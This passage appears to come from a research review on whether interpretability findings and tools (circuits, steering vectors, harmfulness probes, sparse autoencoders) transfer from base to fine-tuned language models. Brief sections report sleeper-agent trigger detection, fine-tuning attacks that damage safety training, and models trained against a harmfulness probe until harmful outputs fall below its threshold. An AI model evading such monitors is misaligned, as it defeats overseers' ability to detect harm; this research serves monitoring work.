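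Before any training took place, Gupta and Gupta also estimated a direction for following the prompt. They added it to the starting model, subtracted it from the trained ones, and compared the results with those for random vectors of the same length. The table gives the share of answers that followed the prompt.

| Model | Intervention | Estimated direction | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Added | 56.9% | 46.0% |
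| After SFT on conflicts | Subtracted | 26.7% | 67.2% |
| After DPO | Subtracted | 42.5% | 70.1% |

The direction still matched the behaviour well after training. In one DPO run, more than 90% of the model's improvement came in the first 160 of 800 steps, while its direction kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.968 with the original. This is the best evidence for amplification by several kinds of training.

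The interventions were imprecise, though. The subtracted vectors were about half as long as a typical activation, and after subtraction the DPO model more often gave neither answer. Adding the direction to the starting model, at a strength low enough to pass all the side-effect checks, reproduced 35% of DPO's gain. The mechanism existed before these nine recipes were applied, but it did not necessarily come from pretraining, because the starting model had already been instruction-tuned.

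Other work from 2026 suggests the same conclusion but doesn't establish where the mechanisms came from. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) describes post-training as tuning a mechanism from pretraining that routes cues in the prompt. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) trained crosscoders on a base model paired with its SFT and reinforcement-learning versions. Most features were shared in both cases, but the few that were not differed markedly between the two kinds of training. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) replaced an eight-dimensional part of a trained model's activations with the original model's while the trained model solved competition mathematics problems. Accuracy fell by 11.7 percentage points more than when a control set of directions was replaced. Part of the gain from training therefore depends on very few dimensions, but the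 signal they carry could have existed before training or been created by it.

### Evidence for new and damaged circuits

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, argue that training for reasoning creates specialised attention heads. They mapped circuits for competition mathematics in Qwen models before and after training, and counted a head as new if it was in the trained model's circuit but not the original's. Distillation from a larger reasoning model kept about two-thirds of the original circuit's heads and added many others. During SFT, about half of the new heads appeared within the first 100 steps, and most stayed. GRPO added fewer, and these appeared and disappeared as the reward rose and fell.

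If the new heads are responsible for reasoning, disabling them should hurt. The researchers disabled 5 to 10 heads at a time in two distilled models, with these results in per cent:

| Heads disabled | 1.5B model, AIME 2025 | 1.5B model, AMC | 7B model, AIME 2025 | 7B model, AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 66.2 | 43.3 | 81.9 |
| New heads | 16.6 | 59.0 | 46.6 | 78.3 |
| Heads only in the original circuit | 23.3 | 53.0 | 43.3 | 83.1 |
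| Heads for trivia questions | 0 | 0 | 50.0 | 79.5 |

In the smaller model, the new heads matter, but on AMC the old heads that had supposedly dropped out matter more. In the larger model, disabling new heads slightly raised one score and lowered the other. AIME has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. The SFT evidence is stronger in one respect, because disabling about 10 new heads drove scores close to zero. But disabling the trivia heads had the same effect in the small distilled model, so a collapse may only mean that the model needs those heads for all the text it generates.

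It is also unclear whether the heads are new. The researchers mapped the original model's circuit on its own style of answer and the reasoning model's circuit on openings such as "Okay, so I have this problem". A head could appear only in the second circuit because the text is different, even if the original model would also use it on that text. Running both models on identical text, as Ward and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

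In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) report that SFT reorganises circuits more than reinforcement learning does. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions with each method, and for each model they learned a mask that selects the attention heads needed for the task. The original model's circuit contained 297 of the 576 heads. The SFT model's circuit retained 52% of these, and the reinforcement-learning model's retained 68%. SFT also made the task depend more on a small group of highly influential heads, which suggests that part of the function had moved to different heads.

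These circuits are so large that much of the overlap would occur by chance. The SFT circuit had about 265 heads, or 46% of the total, so a random selection of that size would include about 46% of the original circuit, barely less than the observed 52%. SFT may have thoroughly reorganised the circuit, or the masks may be unstable and differ between two searches in the same model. The researchers applied reinforcement learning to the SFT model rather than a fresh copy of the original, so the comparison is between SFT alone and SFT followed by reinforcement learning. This suggests that the second stage brought the circuit closer to the original again, a surprising result that needs replication in other models.

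Fine-tuning on bad data can damage a circuit directly. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) studied sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", which a model should complete with "Mary". The researchers fine-tuned a model on corrupted examples, then replaced the attention patterns of individual heads with those of the corrupted model. Nearly all the damage was in the components of the original circuit, although a few additional components took on similar roles. Further training on clean examples restored the original circuit and made it stronger than before, so a diagram of the circuit would have been misleading only while the model was corrupted.

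*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) poses a broader challenge. It covers models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and describes a model's activations during a long answer as moving between a few recurring states, each with its own typical dynamics. Reasoning models had more distinct patterns of transition between states than their parents, and transplanting their dynamics into the parents improved performance on hard problems. The paper concludes that fine-tuning reorganises the whole process of reasoning. This is compatible with the reuse of old components, because a model can run them in a new order, but a list of those components would then leave out the most important change.

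### What seems to decide the outcome

How well the parent could already perform the task is the most promising explanation for the differences between these studies.

| Behaviour | Parent's performance | Result of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking objects in boxes | 66% correct | Old circuit kept and extended |
| Following the prompt over memory | 56% of decided cases | Same main heads and direction |
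| Refusing harmful requests | 21% refused | Parent's direction no longer controls refusal |
| Backtracking while reasoning | Absent | Old direction triggers a new behaviour |

This pattern makes sense because a mechanism must already exist before fine-tuning can amplify it. Jain and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied how often the fine-tuning task had occurred in pretraining. But the rows of the table come from different models and methods, and four cases are too few to establish a rule.

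The learning rate has better experimental support, because Jain and colleagues varied it while holding the task fixed and found that higher rates altered the old skill more deeply. The evidence on length of training is mixed. In the science-question experiments, SFT retained 63.5% of the original circuit after one pass through the data and 59.0% after two, while retention under reinforcement learning rose from 69.8% to 72.5%. Gupta and Gupta's direction barely moved over 800 steps.

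Another possible factor is DPO's penalty for departing from the original model's predictions. Lee and colleagues conjectured that this penalty spreads the changes thinly over all layers, while ordinary fine-tuning is free to make the larger local changes that Jain and colleagues saw. Later results show that such a penalty isn't necessary for preserving a circuit. Rojas Nunez and colleagues used none in their reinforcement learning, and their model's circuit stayed closer to the original's than the SFT model's did, even though its predictions ended up further away.

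None of the main experiments in these case studies measures a loss barrier. Jain and colleagues, including Lubana, mention mode connectivity only as related work. For Lee and colleagues' model, a barrier on ordinary text is unlikely, since the weights before and after DPO are extremely close. If there is none, the two models are connected and contain the same toxic neurons, but differ greatly in how often those neurons activate.

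The learning rate is the most promising link between the two lines of research, since a high rate produced a barrier in Lubana and colleagues' planted-box experiments and could erode the old skill in Jain and colleagues' experiments. Fine-tuning may therefore typically add a wrapper in connected models and make deeper changes in disconnected ones. Testing this would require measuring the barrier and removing the wrapper in the same models, at several learning rates.

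## Automated circuit comparisons between base and fine-tuned models

Automated methods can score every connection in a model, so researchers can extract a circuit before and after fine-tuning and count the components and connections the two circuits share. The main components usually stay the same, while many of the connections between them change. These counts are hard to interpret because circuits extracted from a single model also vary with the examples and the method used.

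### Scoring every connection

Automated methods treat a transformer as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks. An edge joins two nodes if the later one can read the earlier one's output from the residual stream. Activation patching can test a single edge by running the model on a clean prompt, such as "12 + 7 =", and replacing the activation that edge carries with the one from a corrupted prompt, such as "12 − 7 =".

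Each edge needs its own run, so the computation adds up quickly. The ACDC algorithm works roughly this way, removing edges whose replacement has little effect. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, used about 736 GPU-hours to apply it to five small Pythia language models. The largest, Pythia-1.4B, has 80,581 edges.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every edge at once:

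score = (a' − a) · g.

Here a and a' are the edge's activations on the clean and corrupted prompts, and g is the gradient of an output measure, such as the loss, with respect to the edge's activation. This is a first-order approximation like the one for the linear regime, but applied to activations instead of weights.

The estimate fails where the output has levelled off. Suppose the output equals the activation up to a maximum of 1, and the activation is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching in the corrupted activation lowers the output from 1 to 0, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so the score is zero.

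EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) reduces this problem by averaging the gradient over several points, usually five, on the straight line between the two prompts' input embeddings. In the example, the activation at these points is 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4. The gradient is 1 at the first two points and 0 at the other three, so the average is 0.4 and the score is −1.2, close to the true effect of −1. The line between the embeddings involves only one model and is unrelated to the line between two models' weights.

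### Measuring overlap and faithfulness

The highest-scoring edges, often the top 5%, form the circuit. Researchers usually compare two circuits A and B by their Jaccard overlap, the number of edges in both divided by the number in either:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

If two circuits are the same size and share a fraction s of their edges, their Jaccard overlap is J = s/(2 − s). If each circuit is a random 5% of a model's edges, s is 0.05 on average and J is about 0.026.

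Overlap compares lists of edges and doesn't test what the edges do. Faithfulness does, by keeping the circuit's edges at their clean values and patching all the others with corrupted ones. If m is the output measure, then

faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(no edges)] / [m(full model) − m(no edges)].

A faithfulness score of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the full difference between the clean and corrupted runs. The score can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out edges that reduce this difference. For example, if three edges contribute 1.0, 0.8 and −0.8, the full effect is 1.0, but a circuit with only the first two has a score of 1.8.

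### Learning arithmetic

In the entity-tracking study and several other case studies, the parent model could already do the task reasonably well. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead chose tasks the parent did poorly. They fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B, GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B on arithmetic, mostly with LoRA, and used EAP-IG to extract circuits containing 5% of the edges at successive checkpoints.

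The circuits' nodes changed little during fine-tuning, while their edges changed two to three times as fast. Most of the added and removed edges were in the middle layers, and the early layers barely changed. The circuits stabilized as accuracy rose. Edges also changed more than nodes with full fine-tuning, with two other methods that train few parameters, and in the two larger models.

This contrast comes partly from how the researchers count components. A component counts as part of the circuit if any of its edges is, so it would still count as kept even if fine-tuning replaced all of its important connections with others. A 5% circuit in Pythia-1.4B has about 4,000 edges, but the model has only 408 attention heads and MLP blocks. Two random selections of 4,000 edges would share few edges but include nearly all of the same components.

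The rate of change also sums the differences between successive checkpoints, so an edge near the cut-off that drops out and returns counts twice. Wang and colleagues measured how much a circuit changes when they alter some of the examples, but they did not subtract this variation from the changes during fine-tuning.

Using the edge changes to improve training gives better evidence that they matter. Wang and colleagues found the five layers whose edges had changed most, then fine-tuned the original model again with rank-32 LoRA matrices in those layers and rank-8 matrices elsewhere. In a control run, they put the rank-32 matrices in five random layers instead. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

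| Task | Before fine-tuning | Larger matrices in random layers | Larger matrices in the most-changed layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction up to 300 | 18.3 | 77.5 | 82.7 |
| Multiplication and division | 39.8 | 95.5 | 96.0 |
| Continuing number sequences | 15.7 | 81.7 | 92.2 |
| Least common multiple | 18.8 | 90.4 | 92.6 |
| Evaluating linear functions | 32.0 | 97.7 | 99.4 |

The chosen layers did better than the random control on every task, but the gain was large on only two. On most tasks, the researchers also trained the chosen layers at a higher learning rate than the rest of the model. They list no separate rate for the control, so the choice of layers may not explain the whole gain.

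The low starting accuracies are also a problem because a faithful circuit of a model that usually gets the answer wrong mostly reproduces wrong answers. Wang and colleagues define faithfulness as 100% minus the relative gap between the circuit's performance and the model's. By this measure, the circuits from before fine-tuning were quite faithful, at 77.5% for the simplest addition and subtraction task and above 80% for the other four main tasks. The study therefore compares whatever the base model did with these prompts to a working method for arithmetic, so one would expect a large change.

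### Anchoring in base and instruction-tuned models

People's estimates tend to drift towards any number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one, and language models show this anchoring effect too. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) looked for the edges responsible for it in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and their instruction-tuned versions, which are fine-tuned to follow users' requests.

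The experiment used 100 factual questions, rewritten as multiple-choice questions with nine options. A sentence about a slot machine preceded each question and included a number, the anchor. For one question, the correct answer was 27 days, the low anchor was 15 and the high anchor was 49. In the clean prompt, a string of X's replaced the anchor. The output measure was the model's score for the correct option minus its score for the anchor. The circuits contained the top 5% of edges by EAP-IG.

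The base and instruction-tuned circuits shared 64% to 66% of their edges, a Jaccard overlap of 0.47 to 0.49. This is about 18 times the chance level. Within a single model, the circuits for low and high anchors, which are irrelevant numbers, shared 66% to 71% of their edges, a Jaccard overlap of 0.49 to 0.55. By this measure, instruction tuning changed the circuit only slightly more than switching anchors did.

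Owusu and colleagues then tested whether one model's circuit works in another. They chose edges using one variant's ranking and measured their faithfulness in the other variant, with that variant's own weights. The last column of the table is a comparison within one model, using the circuit for the opposite anchor.

| Model tested | Anchor | Its own circuit | The other variant's circuit | Its own circuit for the opposite anchor |
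|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, base | Low | 0.917 | 0.291 | 0.989 |
| Qwen, instruction-tuned | Low | 0.890 | 1.863 | 1.743 |
| Llama, base | Low | 0.678 | 0.405 | 0.689 |
| Llama, instruction-tuned | Low | 0.408 | 0.166 | 0.807 |
| Qwen, base | High | 0.998 | 1.103 | 0.991 |
| Qwen, instruction-tuned | High | 1.066 | 0.875 | 0.461 |
| Llama, base | High | 0.856 | 1.000 | 0.874 |
| Llama, instruction-tuned | High | 0.864 | 0.571 | 0.641 |

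Random sets of edges scored about 0, so the other variant's circuit always carried some of the signal. It usually worked well for high anchors, but for low anchors it recovered far too little in three cases and far too much in the fourth. Across all eight rows, the average distance from a perfect score of 1 was 0.18 for a model's own circuit, 0.29 for its circuit for the opposite anchor, and 0.46 for the other variant's circuit. Instruction tuning therefore reduced transfer more than the similar overlaps would suggest.

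These scores are noisy, though. In the instruction-tuned Llama, the high-anchor circuit reproduced the low-anchor effect twice as well as the low-anchor circuit did, so the drop from 0.408 to 0.166 starts from a poor circuit. In base Qwen, the instruction-tuned model's low-anchor circuit scored only 0.291 on low anchors, but its high-anchor circuit scored 0.777. Whether circuits appear to transfer can therefore depend on which one is tested.

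### How circuits can overlap but fail to transfer

Two circuits can share 65% of their edges and still behave very differently, because a signal may have to pass through several edges in sequence. If a path has three edges, and each independently has a 65% chance of being in the other model's circuit, the whole path has only a 27% chance of being there (0.65³). This is only an illustration, since real circuits have parallel paths and their most important edges may be more likely to be shared.

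Jaccard overlap also counts the highest-scoring edge the same as one that barely made the cut-off, so two circuits could share hundreds of minor edges without sharing the most important one. If the transferred circuit lacks edges that normally suppress the behaviour, it overshoots, which could explain the score of 1.863.

Larger circuits transfer much better. Owusu and colleagues also plotted faithfulness against circuit size, from no edges to all of them, and calculated the area under the curve. With the other variant's ranking, the area was between 0.903 and 0.985, close to the results for a model's own ranking. But even a complete failure among circuits with up to 5% of the edges would lower the area by at most 0.05, because they take up only a twentieth of the horizontal axis. The area can therefore be high even if the circuits small enough for people to study transfer poorly.

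### Choosing between the prompt and memory

*Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned models on prompts that contradict a memorised fact, such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball." It ranked attention heads with a simple gradient score and edges with EAP-IG.

| Model family | Followed the false statement, base | Followed it, instruction-tuned | Top 10 heads in common | Jaccard, top 10 edges | Jaccard, top 50 edges | Jaccard, top 1,000 edges |
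|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 8 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 9 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 9 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

Instruction tuning changed behaviour greatly but left most of the important heads the same. Pandere and colleagues conclude that it adjusts the strength of an existing circuit rather than rewiring it. Disabling the five heads that most favoured the prompt made every model follow the false statement less often, by 31 to 83 percentage points in the base models and 10 to 34 in the instruction-tuned ones. Disabling random heads from the same half of the network had almost no effect on average, which is good evidence that the five heads matter in both variants.

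How stable the edges appear depends on how many the researchers compare. The three families are equally stable over the top 10 edges, but over the top 50, Llama keeps 38 and Qwen only 28. Pandere and colleagues had chosen the cut-off of 50 in advance, along with thresholds of 0.6 for high overlap and 0.3 for low. By these criteria, only Llama showed high overlap, and the results for the other two families were ambiguous.

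In their data, head overlap was also a poor guide to behaviour. When they expanded the false statement into a detailed, convincing passage, the base and instruction-tuned models behaved much more alike, differing by only 0.5 to 12.2 percentage points. Yet the number of shared top heads was 26 out of 30 across the three families, the same as when the models' behaviour differed more.

Pandere and colleagues expect interpretability tools made for a base model to work on its instruction-tuned version, but they did not test this by transferring any tools. Owusu and colleagues found a similar overlap between edges, yet transfer was unreliable, which is a reason for caution.

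### What to compare an overlap with

Random sets are a weak baseline because almost any two circuits from a language model overlap more than chance. A more demanding baseline is the overlap between circuits for different tasks in the same model. Using EAP-IG, Li and Subramani found that this Jaccard overlap averaged 0.56 for circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks. The discovery method affected the circuits more than the task did. When the task was fixed, circuits found with EAP-IG and relevance patching had an overlap of only 0.23. Relevance patching replaces the gradient with a different signal passed backwards through the network.

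Owusu and colleagues' 0.47 to 0.49 is not comparable with the 0.56, because the first figure counts edges and the second counts components. So they don't show that instruction tuning changes a circuit more than switching to an unrelated task does. A model has far fewer components than edges, and EAP-IG tends to pick the same MLP blocks for every task. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, and a circuit with 10% of its components has about 24 members, nearly all of them MLP blocks. Two circuits that each contain 24 of the 26 blocks must share at least 22, which gives a Jaccard overlap of at least 22/26, or about 0.85, whatever the tasks.

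A fair baseline uses the same unit, circuit size and method. For the anchoring circuits, the closest baseline is the overlap of 0.49 to 0.55 between low and high anchors. For arithmetic, Wang and colleagues found that the circuit for addition and subtraction shared 357 of its top 1,000 edges with the circuit for multiplication and division, a Jaccard overlap of 0.22. Edges therefore differ between tasks to some extent, so an overlap near 0.5 between a base model and its fine-tuned version probably reflects more than general-purpose connections. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and cut-offs.

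Discovery methods also disagree about edges. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared ACDC with two gradient-based methods on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. The top 200 edges from the two gradient-based methods overlapped with each other about ten times as much as either set overlapped with ACDC's. ACDC's overlap with them was still 6.6 to 24.5 times a strict chance level, but the test used only ten pairs of prompts.

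### Different circuits for the same computation

Repeated searches find different circuits even when the model, task and method stay the same. Bayat Makou and colleagues had Pythia models continue a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" with "D". They drew the words from four bands based on frequency in the training data, plus a mixed control, and ran ACDC three times per condition on new examples.

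The circuits for rare and common words looked different, and the circuits for rare words were larger. But edges found for only one frequency band also helped with words from other bands. In all but the smallest model, a core of edges that appeared in most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches within one band also found different edges that served the same function.

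To check that their method could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two rules, copying from the prompt under one cue and answering from memory under another. They confirmed that the rules used different components. The resulting circuits differed in both structure and function.

A drop in edge overlap after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence of a new mechanism. Some of the change that Wang and colleagues saw may have occurred only because the search picked a different one of several equally good sets of edges. Owusu and colleagues' failed transfers are stronger evidence of a real difference because transfer tests what the edges do, although noise in the rankings could also have caused some of the failures.

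Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that a common shortcut, keeping all the outgoing edges of every selected component, can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Studies that compare whole heads keep these extra connections by design, so a set of heads can seem to work equally well in two models that depend on different connections between those heads.

EAP-IG may be unreliable for small circuits. When Bayat Makou and colleagues limited it to the same number of edges as ACDC, its circuits recovered 2% to 15% of the accuracy of the larger Pythia models, while ACDC's recovered 79% to 99%. EAP-IG scores each edge separately, so the highest-scoring edges may not form complete paths. Owusu and colleagues reduced this problem by dropping disconnected edges.

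### Circuits during late training

Li and Subramani also followed circuits through the training of OLMo-2-1B, a billion-parameter language model. After about 4 trillion tokens, its developers annealed it, meaning they continued training on selected data while lowering the learning rate. Li and Subramani studied two annealed versions, each trained for about 51 billion more tokens. This annealing was much longer than most fine-tuning, but like fine-tuning, it continued training from an existing checkpoint.

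Reuse measures how uniform a circuit is across examples. It is the share of a typical example's circuit that consists of components found in at least 95% of examples. On multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, annealing raised reuse to 30–33%, from at most 15% through most of the earlier training. On sentences like the one about Mary and John going to the shop, reuse fell from 19–26% to 7%.

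The circuit for the sentences about names also became less important. Before annealing, disabling it reduced accuracy more than disabling a random set of similar components did, by 50% to 70% of the model's normal accuracy. After annealing, the difference was only 9% to 13%. The computation may have spread over more components, or the model may have become more sensitive to random damage. OLMo-2-1B has only 272 components, and Li and Subramani warn that removing even a few at random can badly hurt its performance.

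The two annealed versions ended up with similar values for reuse and importance, so they may resemble each other more than either resembles the model before annealing. But both measures describe the circuits within a single version, so two models could score the same on both and use entirely different components.

### Barriers and circuits in the same models

A limited search of preprints found no study that measures both the loss barrier and circuit overlap for the same pairs of fine-tuned models. In the closest work, Lubana and colleagues compared loss barriers with responses to counterfactual images, and Kwok and colleagues compared them with the similarity of activations. None of the circuit comparisons described here reports the loss along the line between the base and fine-tuned weights.

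Circuit overlap and loss barriers will probably disagree in some cases. Circuit discovery ranks edges and keeps those above a fixed cut-off, so an edge with a score of 0.101 can swap places with one at 0.099 after a tiny change in the weights. Thousands of edges near the cut-off could do the same. Two fine-tunes could therefore be so close in weight space that a barrier between them is nearly impossible, yet have circuits that overlap only moderately. Conversely, the two ReLU networks with swapped neurons have a high barrier despite sharing a mechanism, but a comparison that identifies neurons by position would match each one with the wrong partner.

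A study of both connectivity and circuits could fine-tune one checkpoint many times with different data and learning rates, then measure the barrier between every pair of models on the data used to find the circuits. Extracting each model's circuit several times from different examples would show how much overlap to expect when the model hasn't changed. The most informative test would compare pairs whose weights are equally far apart, to see whether models with low barriers between them can use each other's circuits better than models with high barriers. Without this control, a correlation between low barriers and shared circuits might only show that models that moved less from their shared checkpoint also changed less internally.

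## Transfer tests: reusing probes, steering vectors and feature dictionaries

The most direct way to test whether a finding carries over is to use a tool built for one model, unchanged, on another. Among variants of one checkpoint, probes usually keep working, while steering vectors often lose most of their effect. Both also work to some extent between models that share no checkpoint, so transfer doesn't require a straight low-loss path between the two models' weights.

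### Scoring a borrowed tool

A raw score on the new model is hard to interpret, because the task may be easier or harder there. Careful studies therefore also build the same tool from scratch for the new model and compare the two:

transfer = (borrowed tool − no tool) / (own tool − no tool).

Suppose a model solves 40% of problems without steering, 60% with its own steering vector and 50% with a vector borrowed from another variant. The transfer score is 0.5. A negative score means the borrowed vector made the model worse.

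For probes, researchers usually report the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example (such as a harmful request) scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so 0.5 replaces "no tool" in the formula.

### Probes for harmful requests

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. It then applied each probe, unchanged, to two models derived from the probe's base model: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model fine-tuned on text from DeepSeek-R1. The training prompts came from XSTest, which matches harmful requests with harmless ones that use the same alarming words, such as killing a person and killing a Python process. Every test used types of prompt that were missing from the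 probe's training data. The table gives the AUCs.

| Base model | Base probe on base model | Base probe on reasoning model | Reasoning model's own probe | Base probe on chat model | Chat model's own probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
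| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

By the formula above, the borrowed probes have transfer scores of 0.92 to 0.98. In five of the eight cases, the probe did better on the successor than on the model it came from. On a second set of prompts, drawn mostly from OR-Bench, the change in AUC ranged from −0.015 to +0.053.

Fine-tuning did change the representations, rotating the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one by 17° to 35°, but the size of the rotation did not predict how well the probe transferred. Tsatsos also built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How". Fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's text rotated these by similar amounts, so the rotation was not specific to the safety direction.

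Under simple assumptions, a probe whose target direction has rotated by an angle θ keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation between the two classes (the distance between their average scores, relative to the spread within each class). This predicts that probes on the reasoning models would keep 82% to 86% of the separation, but they kept 88% to 98%, probably because some of the rotation was in directions that don't affect the probes' scores.

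A probe could also keep working after an update because it mainly detects words, which stay the same when the model changes. To check, Tsatsos trained a classifier on the text alone. It reached an AUC of 0.728 on XSTest, well below the probes, but on OR-Bench the gap narrowed to 0.03–0.20. So part of what transferred was probably sensitivity to alarming language, which is weaker evidence of a shared representation of harm.

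Probes for other properties transfer too. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025) reports that probes trained on a base model's activations and answers often predicted the answers the instruction-tuned version would give, when jailbroken, to questions it normally refuses.

*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) describes a harder case, in which an attacker damages a model's safety training by fine-tuning the model on a few samples. A probe from the undamaged model had an AUC of 0.824 to 0.942 on the damaged versions, depending on the layer and the training run. The low end is barely above the AUC of a word-based classifier, 0.813. The test also reused the 400 prompts used to fit the probe, so it measures whether those prompts stay separable, not whether the probe works on new ones.

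A limited search found no comparable test of probes for deception. The closest evidence is a 2024 finding by MacDiarmid and colleagues, as reported by Tsatsos, that directions for detecting a sleeper agent's trigger worked across sleeper agents with different hidden goals if they shared a base model, but not across base models.

### Correct ranking, wrong threshold

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, but flagging prompts also requires a threshold. Suppose two harmless prompts score −2 and −1, two harmful ones score 1 and 2, and the probe flags scores above 0. If fine-tuning lowers every score by 3, the order stays the same and the AUC is still 1, but the probe no longer flags either harmful prompt.

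*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports a similar shift in models trained to lower their score on a fixed harmfulness probe. Scores fell for both harmful and harmless responses, until the average harmful response scored below the threshold. In models trained against a probe that was repeatedly updated, a newly fitted probe could still detect harmfulness in the activations.

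Ordinary updates can also make an old threshold unsuitable. Tsatsos's probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts that sound dangerous in the base models and 38% to 68% in the reasoning models, although the AUCs had hardly changed. New data can have the same effect even if the model stays the same. A threshold that flagged 90% of the harmful prompts in XSTest flagged only 19% to 34% of those in OR-Bench.

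### Feature dictionaries

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) take far more work to train than probes, so reusing them would save more. In tests from 2024, researchers replaced the activations in one layer of a chat model with an SAE's reconstruction and measured how much of the model's ability to predict text remained. According to Tsatsos, Mistral-7B kept 98.85% with an SAE trained on the base model and 99.01% with one trained on the chat model. In Gemma v1 2B, whose weights had changed unusually much during chat training, the base model's SAE did not transfer to the chat model.

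In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested whether an SAE might do worse on a chat model because the text is different or because the model is. They trained SAEs on web-text activations from six base models in the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Switching to chat conversations while keeping the base model raised the share of variance that the SAEs failed to explain by about 5%. Switching to the chat model's activations added only another 2% to 3%. Most of the loss therefore came from the change in text, and SAEs trained on the chat models had the advantage of learning from chat text.

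Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that each feature still means the same thing. Galichin and colleagues examined the 13% to 17% of tokens on which the base and chat models' activations differed most. On these tokens, the two models' sets of active features had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.1 to 0.5. Small changes near the activation threshold may explain part of this mismatch, as in Chopra's SAE comparison.

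Their experiment on refusal is more convincing because it includes an intervention. Using the base model's SAE for Gemma 2 2B, they made two lists of the 64 features that responded most strongly to harmful requests compared with harmless ones, one from the base model's activations and one from the chat model's. Only five features appeared on both lists. They combined the features on each list to approximate the chat model's refusal direction.

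| Source of the feature list | Safe responses to harmful requests after removing the direction | Harmless requests refused after adding it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's activations | about 70% | under 5% |
| Chat model's activations | about 10% | about 50% |

Without intervention, all responses to harmful requests were safe. The SAE's dictionary contained features that control refusal in the chat model, but searching for them in the base model would have turned up mostly the wrong ones. A feature's direction can therefore stay useful after fine-tuning even if its description is no longer accurate.

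SAEs can also transfer across large weight changes unrelated to fine-tuning. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, set half the weights in the attention and MLP matrices of Gemma 2 2B to zero, choosing weights that were small or received weak inputs. In the residual stream at layer 12, the original SAE explained 86.7% of the variance in the pruned model's activations, compared with 88.3% for an SAE trained on the pruned model. The gap was larger for MLP outputs, where the original SAE explained 63.1% and the one trained on the pruned model explained 75.0%.

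The original SAE did better than the new one on another test, which measures whether changing a feature can alter one attribute, such as the country a city is in, without altering others. For MLP outputs, the original SAE's scores averaged 0.61 and the new SAE's 0.36. The new SAEs were trained on the pruned model and should have had the advantage, so they may have been less well trained. If so, they are a weak control and make the original SAE's transfer look better than it was.

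### Steering vectors

Steering vectors are a stricter test than probes, because the later layers also have to respond to the vector as before.

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors that make a model better at mathematics. They added one vector at each layer and kept the weights frozen. They then swapped the vectors among base, instruction-tuned and mathematics versions of the same model. In the table, a transfer score of 1 means that a borrowed set of vectors helped as much as the model's own.

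| Model receiving the vectors | Vectors from the base model | Vectors from the instruction-tuned model | Vectors from the mathematics model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base | – | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, instruction-tuned | 0.94 | – | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 0.36 | 0.21 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | – | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.55 | – | −0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 0.32 | 0.05 | – |
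| Llama-3.1-8B, base | – | 0.28 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.74 | – | – |

Across the 14 swaps, a borrowed set provided a median of 34% of the benefit, and one swap did harm. Sinii and colleagues' conclusion that fine-tuning largely preserves the directions that improve mathematics therefore seems too strong.

The results also depend on which model the vectors come from. Vectors from a base model scored 0.55 to 0.94 in its instruction-tuned version, but vectors from the instruction-tuned version scored only 0.28 to 0.38 in the base model. This fits the asymmetry that Du and colleagues found when they patched activations between base models and their descendants.

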